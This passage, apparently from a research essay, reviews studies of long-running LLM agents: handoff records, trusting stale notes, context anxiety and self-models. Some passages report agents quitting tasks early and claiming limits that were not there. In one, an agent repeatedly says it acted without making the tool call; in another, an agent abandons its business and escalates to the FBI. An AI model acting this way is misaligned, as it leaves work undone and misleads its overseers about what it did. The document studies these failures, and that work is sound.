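Having any record roughly halved the work. The type of record hardly affected the number of bugs fixed, and the full record and the structured notes differed by only three bugs out of 181. The full record reduced the number of events the most, but the agent had to reread it at every call, so it used more tokens than the summary. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found a similar effect in one pair of GPT models, where each step after a handoff cost 1.6 times as much with the raw history as with a summary.

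At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the bug was already fixed, and the new agent only had to leave the repair alone. Devstral, another small model, ended with 62 of the 181 bugs fixed when it had only the files and 89 when it had the full record. KC and Budathoki's breakdown of the results implies that, with only the files, it broke at least 14 of the 61 finished repairs. An agent that can't tell why the code looks as it does may change something that already works, much as the budget agent might rewrite a finished parser.

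A record was most useful after a failed test and a first attempt to fix it, when the files contained the attempt but not the failure that prompted it. At that point, the full or summarized history raised the success rate by as much as 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, although these gains amount to only four and six bugs out of 31.

Notes also help when the earlier session investigated a problem without changing any files. In *STRATUM* (2026), new agents looked for the file responsible for each of eight real bugs. They found it in 21 of 24 attempts when they inherited notes from an earlier session, and in 6 of 24 when they could only search the project. The earlier sessions had investigated the same bugs, so their notes may often have named the right file. The result is therefore strong evidence that notes help a new agent continue the same task, but much weaker evidence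 that they help with new tasks.

These experiments used short histories. The full record in *Handoff Debt* was only around 20,000 tokens, too short for much context rot. Over many hours, keeping the history can become a disadvantage. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three difficult rebuilding tasks for up to 20 hours. They compared a single agent that resumed the same conversation each time it stopped with a series of new sessions that took over the code, each starting with an empty conversation.

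The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks with both models tested. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they also finished clearly ahead on one task, a program for displaying differences between files. The agent that kept its conversation continued making small changes to the same code with little improvement, which the researchers attribute to context rot.

The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks depend on history to different degrees. An agent taking over a half-finished repair needs to know what its predecessor tried, but an agent rebuilding a program can find the remaining errors by running the original and comparing outputs. Starting again therefore loses the rebuilding agent relatively little, and it also leaves behind the old attempts that kept leading it back to the same code. A single agent had passed only about half the hidden tests on the three tasks, so a fresh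 start may help less on projects that are already going well.

Compaction lies between these options. As described earlier, GLM-4.5-Air fixed as many bugs with compaction as with a longer context. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a coding model to decide when to compact. The model passed fewer tests when the researchers overrode these decisions and left the history in place.

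## When an agent should believe its own notes

A coding agent can often run a test instead of relying on its progress file. But for many notes, no test exists or running one would take more work than it could save, so the agent has to decide how far to trust what it wrote before the reset.

Suppose the budget agent reads in its notes that the second bank lists amounts in cents. It can't recall the bank statement that led it to write this, so it is much like a person who hears the claim from a colleague. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. To judge it, the agent needs to know how the writer found out, whether the writer might have been mistaken, and whether anything has changed since.

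Unlike most testimony, an agent's notes were written by the same model that reads them. The agent has little reason to suspect dishonesty, but it probably shares the writer's blind spots. If the agent misread a statement because it expected a certain format, the same expectation will make the note look right an hour later. The agent therefore learns little from finding its own note plausible.

### Otto's notebook

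In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

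They point to four features of the case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information is directly available to him.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider it arguable whether the last is a requirement for belief.

The harness largely determines whether an agent's notes have the first two features. Claude's knowledge base in the Pokémon runs was in the context at every call, so it was at least as available as Otto's notebook. A directory of files that the agent seldom opens falls well short. The fourth feature is missing when a separate program extracts the notes, or when a summary adds a task that nobody set. (Whether a model can consciously endorse anything is another matter. The nearest equivalent is that the agent reached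 a conclusion and chose to save it.)

An agent often should not endorse its notes automatically. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who once mistakenly wrote that the museum was on 51st Street. He believes his notebook just as Otto does, so he walks to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers's conditions concern whether an entry counts as a belief, not whether its owner is right to hold it. Otto's habit is reasonable because museums rarely move. A coding agent's notes can quickly become outdated because they describe a program that the agent itself changes every few minutes.

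### Four ways a note can mislead

The budget agent's notes could lead it astray in four ways:

- A note may be false when written. The agent misreads a statement and records that the second bank lists amounts in cents.
- A note may become outdated. "All tests pass" was true until the agent edited the parser.
- A note may record a guess as a fact. The agent supposes that blank rows stand for pending payments and writes "Blank rows are pending payments".
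- The agent may misapply a true note. "Read the day before the month" is right for the third bank, and the agent applies it to the first.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) provides some evidence of how common these errors are. Lee, Choi and colleagues gave agents lessons from past runs in settings such as simulated households, crafting games and shopping services. They then examined 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without lessons. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failure with a successful run and assigned a cause.

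The judge found that the agent had followed a wrong lesson in 70 cases, misused a valid lesson or applied it outside its scope in 86, and overlooked a better lesson in 28. Misapplying valid lessons was therefore at least as common as following wrong ones. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 cases, which is unsurprising because agents sometimes fail tasks they usually solve. These causes are uncertain because the judge worked from the agent's stated reasoning.

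Many of the wrong lessons in this study were probably guesses. The program that wrote them was given whether a run had succeeded but had to infer which actions caused the result. The study has no category for outdated notes.

Memory software can also turn a guess into a fact without the agent's involvement. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations. In four constructed sessions, a very small sample, someone mentioned in passing that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status, but in a session that neither product was given. Both products recorded her promotion as fact, with nothing to suggest that it might be out of date. An agent using that record wrongly approved 69 percent of her access requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. When the original session included the correction, both products updated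 the entry and the agent wrongly approved none of her requests.

### When a check is worth its cost

According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), an agent commits a kind of hallucination when it assumes its memory is accurate without validating it. But validating a note takes time, and for some notes that time is better spent on the task.

Suppose that a note is false with probability p, that relying on a false note wastes L steps, and that a decisive check takes c steps. Relying on the note costs pL steps on average. Checking it costs c steps whether or not it is true. The agent should therefore check when

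```
pL > c
```

If L is 500 and c is 20, the two sides are equal at p = 20/500 = 0.04, so the agent should check the note if it expects more than one such note in 25 to be false. If the tests take only two steps to run, the threshold drops to 0.004, and the agent should run them almost every time.

A check that misses some errors is less useful. If it catches half of the false notes, checking avoids only half of pL, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

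For a note that was true when written, p depends on how quickly the fact it records changes. If the fact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing at each step, the probability that it has changed passes 0.04 after about 400 steps. The walls of a Pokémon cave never change, so one careful test of a note about them is enough for the rest of the game.

When an agent has several notes and can check only a few, it should first check those with the largest pL (assuming the checks take about the same effort). *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how well models do this. An agent inherited six one-line notes about a business and could look up the original records behind two of them before making a decision. According to one note, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company should not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, but nobody had updated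 the note. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount a tempting response.

Six Claude and GPT models looked up that note in 20 percent of runs, less than the 33 percent expected from picking two notes at random. The agent followed the outdated note in 116 of the 150 runs where the ban had lapsed and it chose its own checks. Whenever it looked up the current record, it made the decision that record supported.

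Nakayashiki then had the harness replace one of the agent's two checks with the right check, which raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150. In ten other models, the same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 out of 250. The models could use the correction when the harness supplied it, but they did not look for it themselves.

Part of the reason seems to be that the note was worded as if the matter were settled. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral statements, the agents looked up the note in 67 percent of runs. Nakayashiki's earlier work also found that agents mostly check notes that support the plan they already have. Checking those notes is a sensible way to look for errors in the plan, but an agent that has already ruled out the discount won't find out that it could have used it.

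These results don't show that the agents' choices were unreasonable in general. The experiment was designed so that the ban lapsed, but in a real company most bans might still be in force. When the agents could make four checks, they looked up the note in 89 percent of runs, so they evidently gave it a low priority rather than avoiding it. Nakayashiki ran all the replications, so independent confirmation would be useful.

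### Why agents misjudge the risk

An agent rarely has a good estimate of p because it seldom learns which of its notes were false. If a wrong note about cents distorts the monthly totals, the agent may repair the totals without tracing the fault to the note. Even if it finds the faulty note, it will forget the lesson at the next reset unless it saves it. So the agent has to judge a note mostly from its text, and the features it relies on can be misleading.

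The wording of a claim has a particularly strong effect on whether a model believes it. Kwon gave five models the same false claim and changed only how it was expressed. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly approved 81 percent of requests. With "probably", the rate was between 0 and 40 percent, and with "recorded but never verified" it was at most 1 percent. Attributing the claim to an official system had no effect. Models are right to discount a hedged claim, but this helps only if the hedge is still in the note when they read it.

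Dates can mislead in a similar way. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. In one scenario, the prompt included a current calendar entry for Room B and an outdated note about Room A. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but it followed one that looked newer than the calendar in up to 100 percent of cases. A date one day later was enough to cause this, although a heading that identified the text as a note removed the effect.

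The larger models read the dates correctly and trusted the claim with the newer date, which would normally be sensible. But this can mislead an agent, because copying an old claim into today's progress file can give it a new date. The agent needs the date of the original observation. The models tested were all small and were given fixed prompts, so the size of the effect may be different in current agents.

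Sometimes nothing in the text suggests that a note is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios to test whether models notice that a stored belief no longer holds. Models had trouble recognizing that a change in one part of a user's life should invalidate a related memory, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question. According to Hu and Ramachandran, the best model scored 55.2 percent. The budget agent would face the same difficulty if it switched date libraries, because the switch could make a note about the parser false even if the note doesn't mention the library.

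### Ten copies of one observation

Copying an observation into more notes makes it look better supported but adds no evidence. Suppose an agent reads a bank statement to determine which of two equally likely formats it uses, and each reading is right 80 percent of the time. If three independent readings agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.2³/(0.2³ + 0.8³), or about 0.015. This is below the threshold of 0.04 in the earlier example, so the agent can proceed. If it reads the statement once and copies the result into ten notes, the chance of error is still 0.2, so it should check.

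An agent can easily accumulate copies of a single conclusion. It writes the conclusion in its notes, the summary repeats it, and the next session adds it to a handoff. Gemini's goal list and summaries could have looked like independent evidence about the TEA in this way. An agent that reads only the resulting texts can't tell how many observations they came from.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed this process over 150 steps. The store began with ten records of a made-up company's financial figure, nine of them with the same wrong digit. At each step, the harness picked eight records at random, asked a model for the figure, and added its answer to the store without removing any records.

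With five small models, 173 of 220 runs ended with mostly false records. Most of the others ended with mostly true ones, and very few finished in between. The same model could produce opposite results from almost the same evidence. Gemma 3 27B gave the true figure 148 times out of 150 in one run and the false figure 146 times in another. The more false records the models saw, the more likely they were to repeat the error, even though most of those records were eventually their own earlier answers.

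Knowledge from training gave the models some protection against false records. In a version with real facts, at steps where every record the model saw was false, the models repeated the error 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. An agent can't know from training what it did an hour ago, so it is likely to repeat errors in notes about its own work at a rate near the higher figure.

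Accepting only answers that agreed with the majority made matters worse when the store began mostly false, because it rejected corrections. Adding 15 verified records helped more when they came first. The store then ended up mostly false in 20 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent when they came last and 47 percent without them. Each figure is based on only 15 runs, but the three conditions ranked the same in a larger test. An agent should therefore check a doubtful note before relying on it, to avoid wasted work and to stop the error from being copied.

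The exact rates depend on the setup. Choosing records by similarity instead of at random changed the share of runs that went wrong by up to 50 percentage points. Many agents can also edit or delete their notes.

An error can also spread without anyone copying the sentence that states it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how an agent acts on a faulty lesson, and the record of that action becomes the source of a new lesson with the same fault. Deleting the first lesson then no longer removes the error. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found an effect of this kind in a driving agent that learned from stored examples. The agent immediately did worse when the harness stored the agent's own past outputs than when it stored correct ones. Adding noise to the initial examples also made performance decline within 500 runs, but this happened even when the memory did not change,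 so it shows that bad examples do direct harm, not that they spread.

### The cost of too much distrust

An agent can't realistically check every note. In the earlier example, the harness compacted the history about every 65 actions. If the agent had 20 notes and each took 20 actions to check, checking them all would take 400 actions and span about six compactions. If it restarted the checks after each compaction, it would never return to the budget program. It could avoid this by recording what it had checked and when, but then it would have to trust that note too.

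Rejecting a note without checking it is usually worse. Suppose a note has a 4 percent chance of being false and its contents took 300 steps to establish. Redoing the work wastes 288 steps on average, compared with 20 for either relying on the note or checking it. Claude wasted steps this way when it retested walls it had already recorded as solid. If the budget agent rejects its notes, it might find a change it can't remember making, assume that someone else made it by mistake, and undo its own repair.

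In Kwon's experiments, all five models made the right decision every time when they had a correct note about a person's access and no warning. When the prompt included a general warning that the note was unreliable and must not be trusted, they referred every request to a human. The warning prevented wrong approvals only because the models stopped making decisions.

Kwon then gave three of the models a directory that listed Alice's real access. They decided correctly in every case, even when the note was wrong. Further tests suggested that this was because of the directory rather than the warning. The directory was always right by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both the note and the directory are doubtful.

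Rereading the source each time can also use fewer tokens than keeping notes. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, had two small models list patients' medications after someone had withdrawn or replaced a record. When the records were only a few hundred tokens long, rereading all of them used less than half as many tokens as any system that extracted notes and kept them up to date. At about 10,000 tokens, the notes used fewer tokens overall after between 2 and 14 uses, partly because the models didn't finish extracting everything. Rereading only the relevant documents used the fewest tokens at every length. The budget agent may do better to note where a short page of bank documentation is than what it contains.

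### What each remedy catches

The table compares five common remedies by the errors they can reveal.

| Remedy | False when written | Outdated | Guess stored as fact | Misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the source | If the source contradicts the note | Only if it leads to newer records | Usually | Sometimes, if it shows the original circumstances |
| Date of the observation | No | Signals a risk | No | No |
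| Confidence wording | No | No | Yes, if it survives rewriting | No |
| Fresh reviewer | With independent evidence | With current evidence | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Test | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it covers the present use |

Lee and colleagues gave agents the same lessons with and without links to the runs that produced them. Their system, WikiTrace, instructs the agent to open the original run when a lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails. With the links, failures caused by wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13, but failures caused by misused lessons rose from two to six. The average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2, and each task cost 17 percent more.

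Opening the source helped most when the agent had a reason to doubt its plan. After a failed action, an unexpected observation or a doubt about a lesson, the agent scored 10.4 points higher than without links, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. But agents with WikiTrace also did better in runs where they never opened a source, and used fewer lessons in those runs. Some of the benefit probably came from the instruction to question the lessons, which the comparison agents didn't receive.

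Knowing where a record came from is useful only if some sources are more reliable than others. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, marking each record's source made no difference unless the marks correlated with whether the records were true. If an agent labels all its own conclusions "from my notes", the label doesn't help it tell which of them are true.

Dates show only that a note may be outdated. Nakayashiki told agents when the latest source record behind each of six notes had appeared, but this didn't noticeably direct their checks to the note that mattered. Telling them to prioritize notes that limit one of their options did, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The outdated note that mattered was of that kind, so the instruction would probably help less if the error were in another kind of note.

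A hedge works best as part of the claim. In Kwon's tests, a separate label marking the value as unreconciled reduced one Claude model's wrong approvals from 77 to 18 percent but had no effect on two other models. When the notes were correct, the same label made some models refer cases to a human needlessly. Hedging also can't help when the agent was confident but wrong as it wrote the note.

A fresh reviewer needs more than the notes to find errors in them. In the Pokémon runs, for example, Claude's critic at first accepted the false entry about Mt. Moon. A reviewer with the test results or original records could catch many more errors.

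Tests are the most general remedy because they don't depend on why a note is wrong. They can also catch a misapplied note, as the first bank's test did in the earlier example session. But they miss a misunderstanding that the agent also wrote into the test.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes keeping only the records of past runs and writing new guidance from them for each task. Of the memory designs compared in its experiments, this one had the highest overall success rate and used the fewest model calls on average. An agent that never stores its guesses can't later mistake them for facts, though the same model may make the same wrong inference again from the same records.

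## What the failures show about an agent's model of itself

When the budget agent rewrites a parser it has already finished, it may be wrongly assuming that it would remember having finished. An agent's self-model here means the assumptions about its memory, past actions and remaining context that its behaviour reflects. A model's statements about its memory are weaker evidence of these assumptions than its behaviour, because it can explain correctly that a reset erases its history and then write a note that makes sense only to a reader who remembers the situation.

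An agent could misjudge how much context remains, what it has already done, or what it will know later. Each error would show in the agent's behaviour, but the same behaviour can have other causes.

| What the agent misjudges | Behaviour that would point to this | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How much context remains | It finishes early with room to spare, or runs out halfway through a change | It thinks the work is done, or finds it too hard |
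| What it has already done | It repeats finished work, or relies on work it never did | The summary left something out, a note is false, or the agent is continuing a pattern |
| What it will know later | Its notes depend on facts that only the current context contains | It didn't foresee which facts would matter, or had little room for notes |

### Context anxiety

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it judged that its context was nearly full. The evidence for this behavior, called "context anxiety", concerns only when the model stops and what it does beforehand, not whether it feels anxious.

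Cognition observed the same behaviour when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. An instruction at the start of the prompt to keep working wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated it at the end.

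Cognition also got the model to behave normally by turning on its one-million-token context window, then a test feature, and capping use at 200,000 tokens. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the usable space stayed the same and only the apparent limit changed. But Cognition gives no counts, and the test version may have differed in other ways.

Sonnet 4.5 also changed other behaviour as its context filled. It ran more tool calls in parallel early on than near the limit, where it wrote more notes. If the model was estimating how much context it had left, that would explain both these changes and the early finishes, whereas a simple tendency to stop too soon would explain only the early finishes.

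Sonnet 4.5 could still finish early after compaction, even though most of the context window was free again. In the earlier example, compaction cuts the context from 160,000 tokens to 30,000. This suggests that the model didn't judge its remaining room only by the length of its context. Anthropic attributes the behavior to the same agent continuing on a shortened history, without a clean slate. Perhaps the summary described a long session that was nearly over, and the model continued from that description.

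Resets gave the agent a clean slate and stopped it from finishing early, but they complicated the harness, slowed each run and used extra tokens.

Anthropic at first reported that the behaviour had largely disappeared with Opus 4.5. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* later described the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight". Neither account includes figures on how often either model finished early.

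### Estimating the work and the room left

An agent has a reason to wrap up when it expects the remaining work to need more tokens than it has left. It can therefore stop too early if it underestimates how many tokens it has left, as Cognition observed, or overestimates how many the work needs.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for the second error in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. Even the longest solutions fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models searched each attempt for statements that the task was too long or complex to complete.

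The model gave up and cited such a limit in 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 percent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11 percent of Sonnet 4.5's. The puzzles required a single answer, without tools or compaction, so these results don't contradict what Anthropic and Cognition saw in long coding sessions.

Attempts that contained these statements were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, after allowing for the model and the number of disks. Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model afterwards how many tokens its solution had required. The models overestimated by 24 percent when they had shown signs of context anxiety and underestimated by 19 percent when they hadn't. The researchers conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up.

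The evidence for that conclusion is weak. An estimate made afterwards can't show what the model expected before it stopped. The researchers also divided each estimate by the number of tokens the model had used, which is small when a model gives up early. If its estimate was for a full solution, the ratio would be high even if the estimate was accurate.

They then trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on correct solutions that contained no such statements. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63 to 34 percent, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one to two out of 30. Most of those puzzles were probably too hard for the model, so its doubts about finishing them had been largely justified.

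In a more direct test, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked three models how long their current context was, using the same 50 prompts for each (*Context Language Models*). On longer prompts, the models tended to repeat the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate. The estimates improved when the researchers inserted a token count partway through the prompt, especially if the count came near the end.

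A model that underestimates the length of its context overestimates the room left, whereas Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the room left. An agent that overestimates it would be more likely to run out of context in the middle of a feature than to stop early. Both results may be right, since they come from different models and settings, but they give no reason to expect the same bias in every Claude model.

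An agent may also be wrong about what happens when its context fills up. If the harness will compact the history, a full context only interrupts the work. Sonnet 4.5 might have finished early because it expected the session to end, in which case a perfect token count would not have helped.

### Past actions and later knowledge

Repeated work is less convincing evidence of a faulty self-model. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) tests agents on tasks of up to 24 turns, giving them either all the facts they need or only a sliding window of their history. It counts tool calls that look up information separately from those that advance the task. Agents with missing information had to query the environment again. These repeated queries can increase even when the completion rate doesn't fall, so a test that records only completed tasks would miss them.

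An agent that looks up information it no longer has is acting as though it knows the information is missing, as a good self-model would lead it to do. It would be more revealing if the agent redid work that a reliable record in its context showed as finished, or relied on work that no record showed it had done.

An agent's notes are some evidence of what it expects to know later. In Cognition's Devin, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote summaries and notes without being told to, and Cognition tried relying on these instead of its own memory system. Performance fell, partly because the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Cognition concluded that the model "didn't know what it didn't know".

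The model may have assumed it would remember the rest, but it is hard for any writer to predict which details will matter, and summaries written on the harness's instructions leave out important facts too. A phrase with no meaning outside the current context, such as "try the other way" in the adventure-game note, is a better sign of a false assumption. The agent could have avoided that mistake without predicting anything, just by taking into account that its reader wouldn't be able to see the room.

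### The comparison with amnesia

Viewers of Claude's Pokémon runs have compared the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories but keeps many from before the illness or injury. Similarly, Claude retains what it learned in training but loses the events of an hour ago unless they are recorded in its context or notes. The quality of the notes therefore matters a great deal, since one false entry can mislead Claude for days because it remembers nothing that would contradict it.

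The comparison fails in other respects. People with this kind of amnesia can often still learn skills through practice, even if they don't remember practising. An agent's weights don't change while it works, so it has to store a new skill as text or code. But until the harness shortens the history, the agent has an exact record of everything it has done, which no person has.

The agent's memory loss is also something engineers can change. With a permanent log like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents, an agent can reread the events just before a particular moment, whereas a patient can't recover lost hours.

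The comparison with amnesia is least helpful for understanding an agent's model of itself. A person who develops amnesia once had an ordinary memory and may still expect to remember things, whereas a language model has never had a memory of its work that lasted beyond its context. If it writes notes as though it will remember the situation, it may have picked up that style from its training text, most of which comes from people with ordinary memories.

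### From failures to a faulty self-model

The argument that these failures reveal a faulty self-model has four premises:

1. After a reset or compaction, an agent knows about its earlier work only through its context and what it can look up.
2. To work well across such breaks, it has to act in ways that fit this fact.
3. Agents often act in ways that don't fit it.
4. False assumptions about themselves explain this better than the alternatives do.

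The first premise follows from how the models work. The second is mostly true, although a harness that keeps a complete log or an automatic map makes it less important. Many examples support the third, but they don't show how common such failures are, because people are more likely to report a failure than an uneventful session.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. We could easily make it true by definition, by calling every mistake about the past a faulty self-model, but the term would then add nothing to a description of the mistake. To say that an assumption explains an agent's behaviour, we need some reason to think the behaviour would change if only the assumption changed. For context anxiety, we have that kind of reason because Cognition changed the apparent context limit.

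In many other cases, a different change removes the failure. The agents in *Governance Decay* stopped breaking a rule as soon as the rule was back in the summary, so missing information is enough to explain what they did. In the Pokémon runs, many of Opus 4.5's long delays happened because it failed to see objects, such as the tree outside the gym. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early when rebuilding atlas because it planned poorly, and better instructions reduced this problem.

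Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. In one experiment, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the description of an agent's task with "xxxx". In WebShop, a simulated online shop, buying looks like the next step once every option on a page is selected, but without the description the agent can't know whether it has the right product. Agents generally acted more often in situations like this than in ones where a choice was still open.

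An agent can therefore continue a visible pattern without relying on any belief about what it has done. This might explain the 842 identical requests in Gemini's Pokémon run at least as well as a false belief about its menu tool would.

### Vending-Bench

If a full context caused most breakdowns, they should begin around the time the context fills. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with agents running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered goods by email and told a second agent when to stock the machine. The first agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Most runs used around 25 million tokens.

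Every model had runs that went badly wrong. The table gives the average number of simulated days before each model's history reached the 30,000-token limit and before its sales stopped.

| Model | History full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
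| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

Backlund and Petersson report a correlation of 0.167 between the two columns and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. But the low correlation is almost entirely due to Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so they probably come from a single run.

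The higher correlation doesn't show that memory limits caused the breakdowns either. A model that sends more messages per simulated day fills its history in fewer days and also reaches any given message count sooner. The message rate alone could therefore make the two columns rise together.

The comparison also tests only whether growing input causes breakdowns. Once the history was full, the input stopped growing, but the agent kept losing older material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after the history filled. This is evidence against growing input as the cause, but the agent may still have failed because it lost something it needed.

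The transcripts are better evidence. In a typical breakdown, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date and tried to stock the machine that morning, but the goods arrived later in the day. Instead of waiting or checking again, it started doing something unrelated. For eight of the nine models, 30,000 tokens held more than a month of history, so an email from a few days earlier would normally still have been in the context. The agent had misread the email or made an unwarranted assumption.

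In some runs, the agent also made mistakes about its own actions. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent notices that it was closing the business. It then treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't make the tool call, and it continued like this for about 1,300 messages. It may have wrongly assumed that it had acted, or it may have been copying its own earlier messages.

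Backlund and Petersson also varied the history limit for GPT-4o mini. The model did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, and it didn't use its memory tools noticeably more when the limit was lower. A model that took account of its own memory should have relied more on notes at the lower limit, provided it had some indication of what the limit was.

All of these models are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the simulation to a full year. In a newer test of a different kind, a lack of context space does seem to have stopped progress. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B twelve hours for each of ten programming and optimization tasks, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens. The agent stopped improving its results within two hours when it had no way to shorten its context, but kept improving them throughout when it could use summaries or edit its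 context.

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more general difficulty for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei is outside the game, which he sees through a screen and affects through a controller, so he can think about it without thinking about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can change her too.

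For an embedded agent like Emmy, the future self is "just another part of the environment". To make long-term plans, she has to trust that self to pursue her goals sensibly, even though she can't predict exactly what it will do. Similarly, someone visiting a new city might plan the driving route in advance but leave the details for their future self to work out. The budget agent faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it writes a handoff.

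An agent playing Pokémon looks like Alexei, since it can affect the game only by pressing buttons. But its notes and summaries are ordinary data on a computer, which the harness, another program or the agent itself can change.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent can sometimes tell that a history is false because it contains an action the agent would never have chosen. But Orseau and Ring construct an environment that repeatedly lets the history grow by a fixed number of steps, cuts off the second half of those steps, and alters the last remaining observation. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have chosen, so it never notices that it has forgotten more and more steps.

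Another of their proofs uses an environment that rewards the agent only when it departs from an earlier action, and otherwise returns it to the same memory. An agent that always makes the same choice from the same memory never earns the reward. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses at random earns it half the time. A coding agent that never records its failed approaches is in a similar position, although harnesses usually add some randomness to the model's choice of words, so the agent may eventually try something else.

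The failures of long-running agents could be a practical example of Emmy's difficulty. A limited agent has to rely on records it wrote earlier, which may since have become wrong or been changed, and it can't check them all. If so, better models would make fewer mistakes but never stop making them.

Alternatively, the failures could come from engineering limits of particular models and harnesses. Context anxiety largely or completely disappeared between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which supports this view. Engineers can also give an agent some of the separation that Alexei has from his world. Managed Agents keeps its log outside the environment where the agent's code runs, so the agent's mistakes there are unlikely to damage the log.

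Shao and colleagues did nearly the reverse by storing the agent's context, including the record of its past turns, as a file the agent could rewrite. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B received more data than its 32,000-token context could hold and later had to return particular values exactly. Claude Fable 5.1 studied earlier attempts and wrote a guide explaining how the agent's memory worked, what to do with the data and how to check that it had been stored correctly. On new examples, the guide raised Qwen's accuracy from 38.3 to 74.2 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored between 94 and 100 percent on the full set of memory tests before it received an improved guide.

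These results favour the engineering explanation for most of the failures seen so far. The embedded-agency explanation is harder to test because it predicts only that some errors will remain, not how many. In practice, it is a reason to keep independent records and checks even when a new model makes few mistakes.

### Separating the explanations

The guide in that test combined facts about the agent's memory with practical instructions, so it's unclear which helped. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same correct notes and files and vary only what it learns about its memory. One group of budget agents might read that the harness cleared their context after action 3,180 and that they wrote the notes themselves but won't remember doing so. A second group would read an unrelated paragraph of the same length, and a third a general reminder to work carefully.

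If the first group repeated finished work less often than both of the others, a false assumption about memory would be the likely cause. If all three groups did equally badly, poor planning or habit would be a more likely cause, since the notes already contain the necessary information. The researchers should also repeat the test with one false note, in case the agents in the first group had become more willing to believe anything in their notes. They would need about 120 runs per group to reliably detect a fall from 30 to 15 percent in the share of runs with repeated work.

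To study context anxiety, researchers could vary the displayed number of remaining tokens while keeping the real number the same, and tell half of the agents that compaction will let the work continue at the limit. If telling them this prevented early finishes whatever number was displayed, the agents had probably been wrong about what happens at the limit, not about how close it was.

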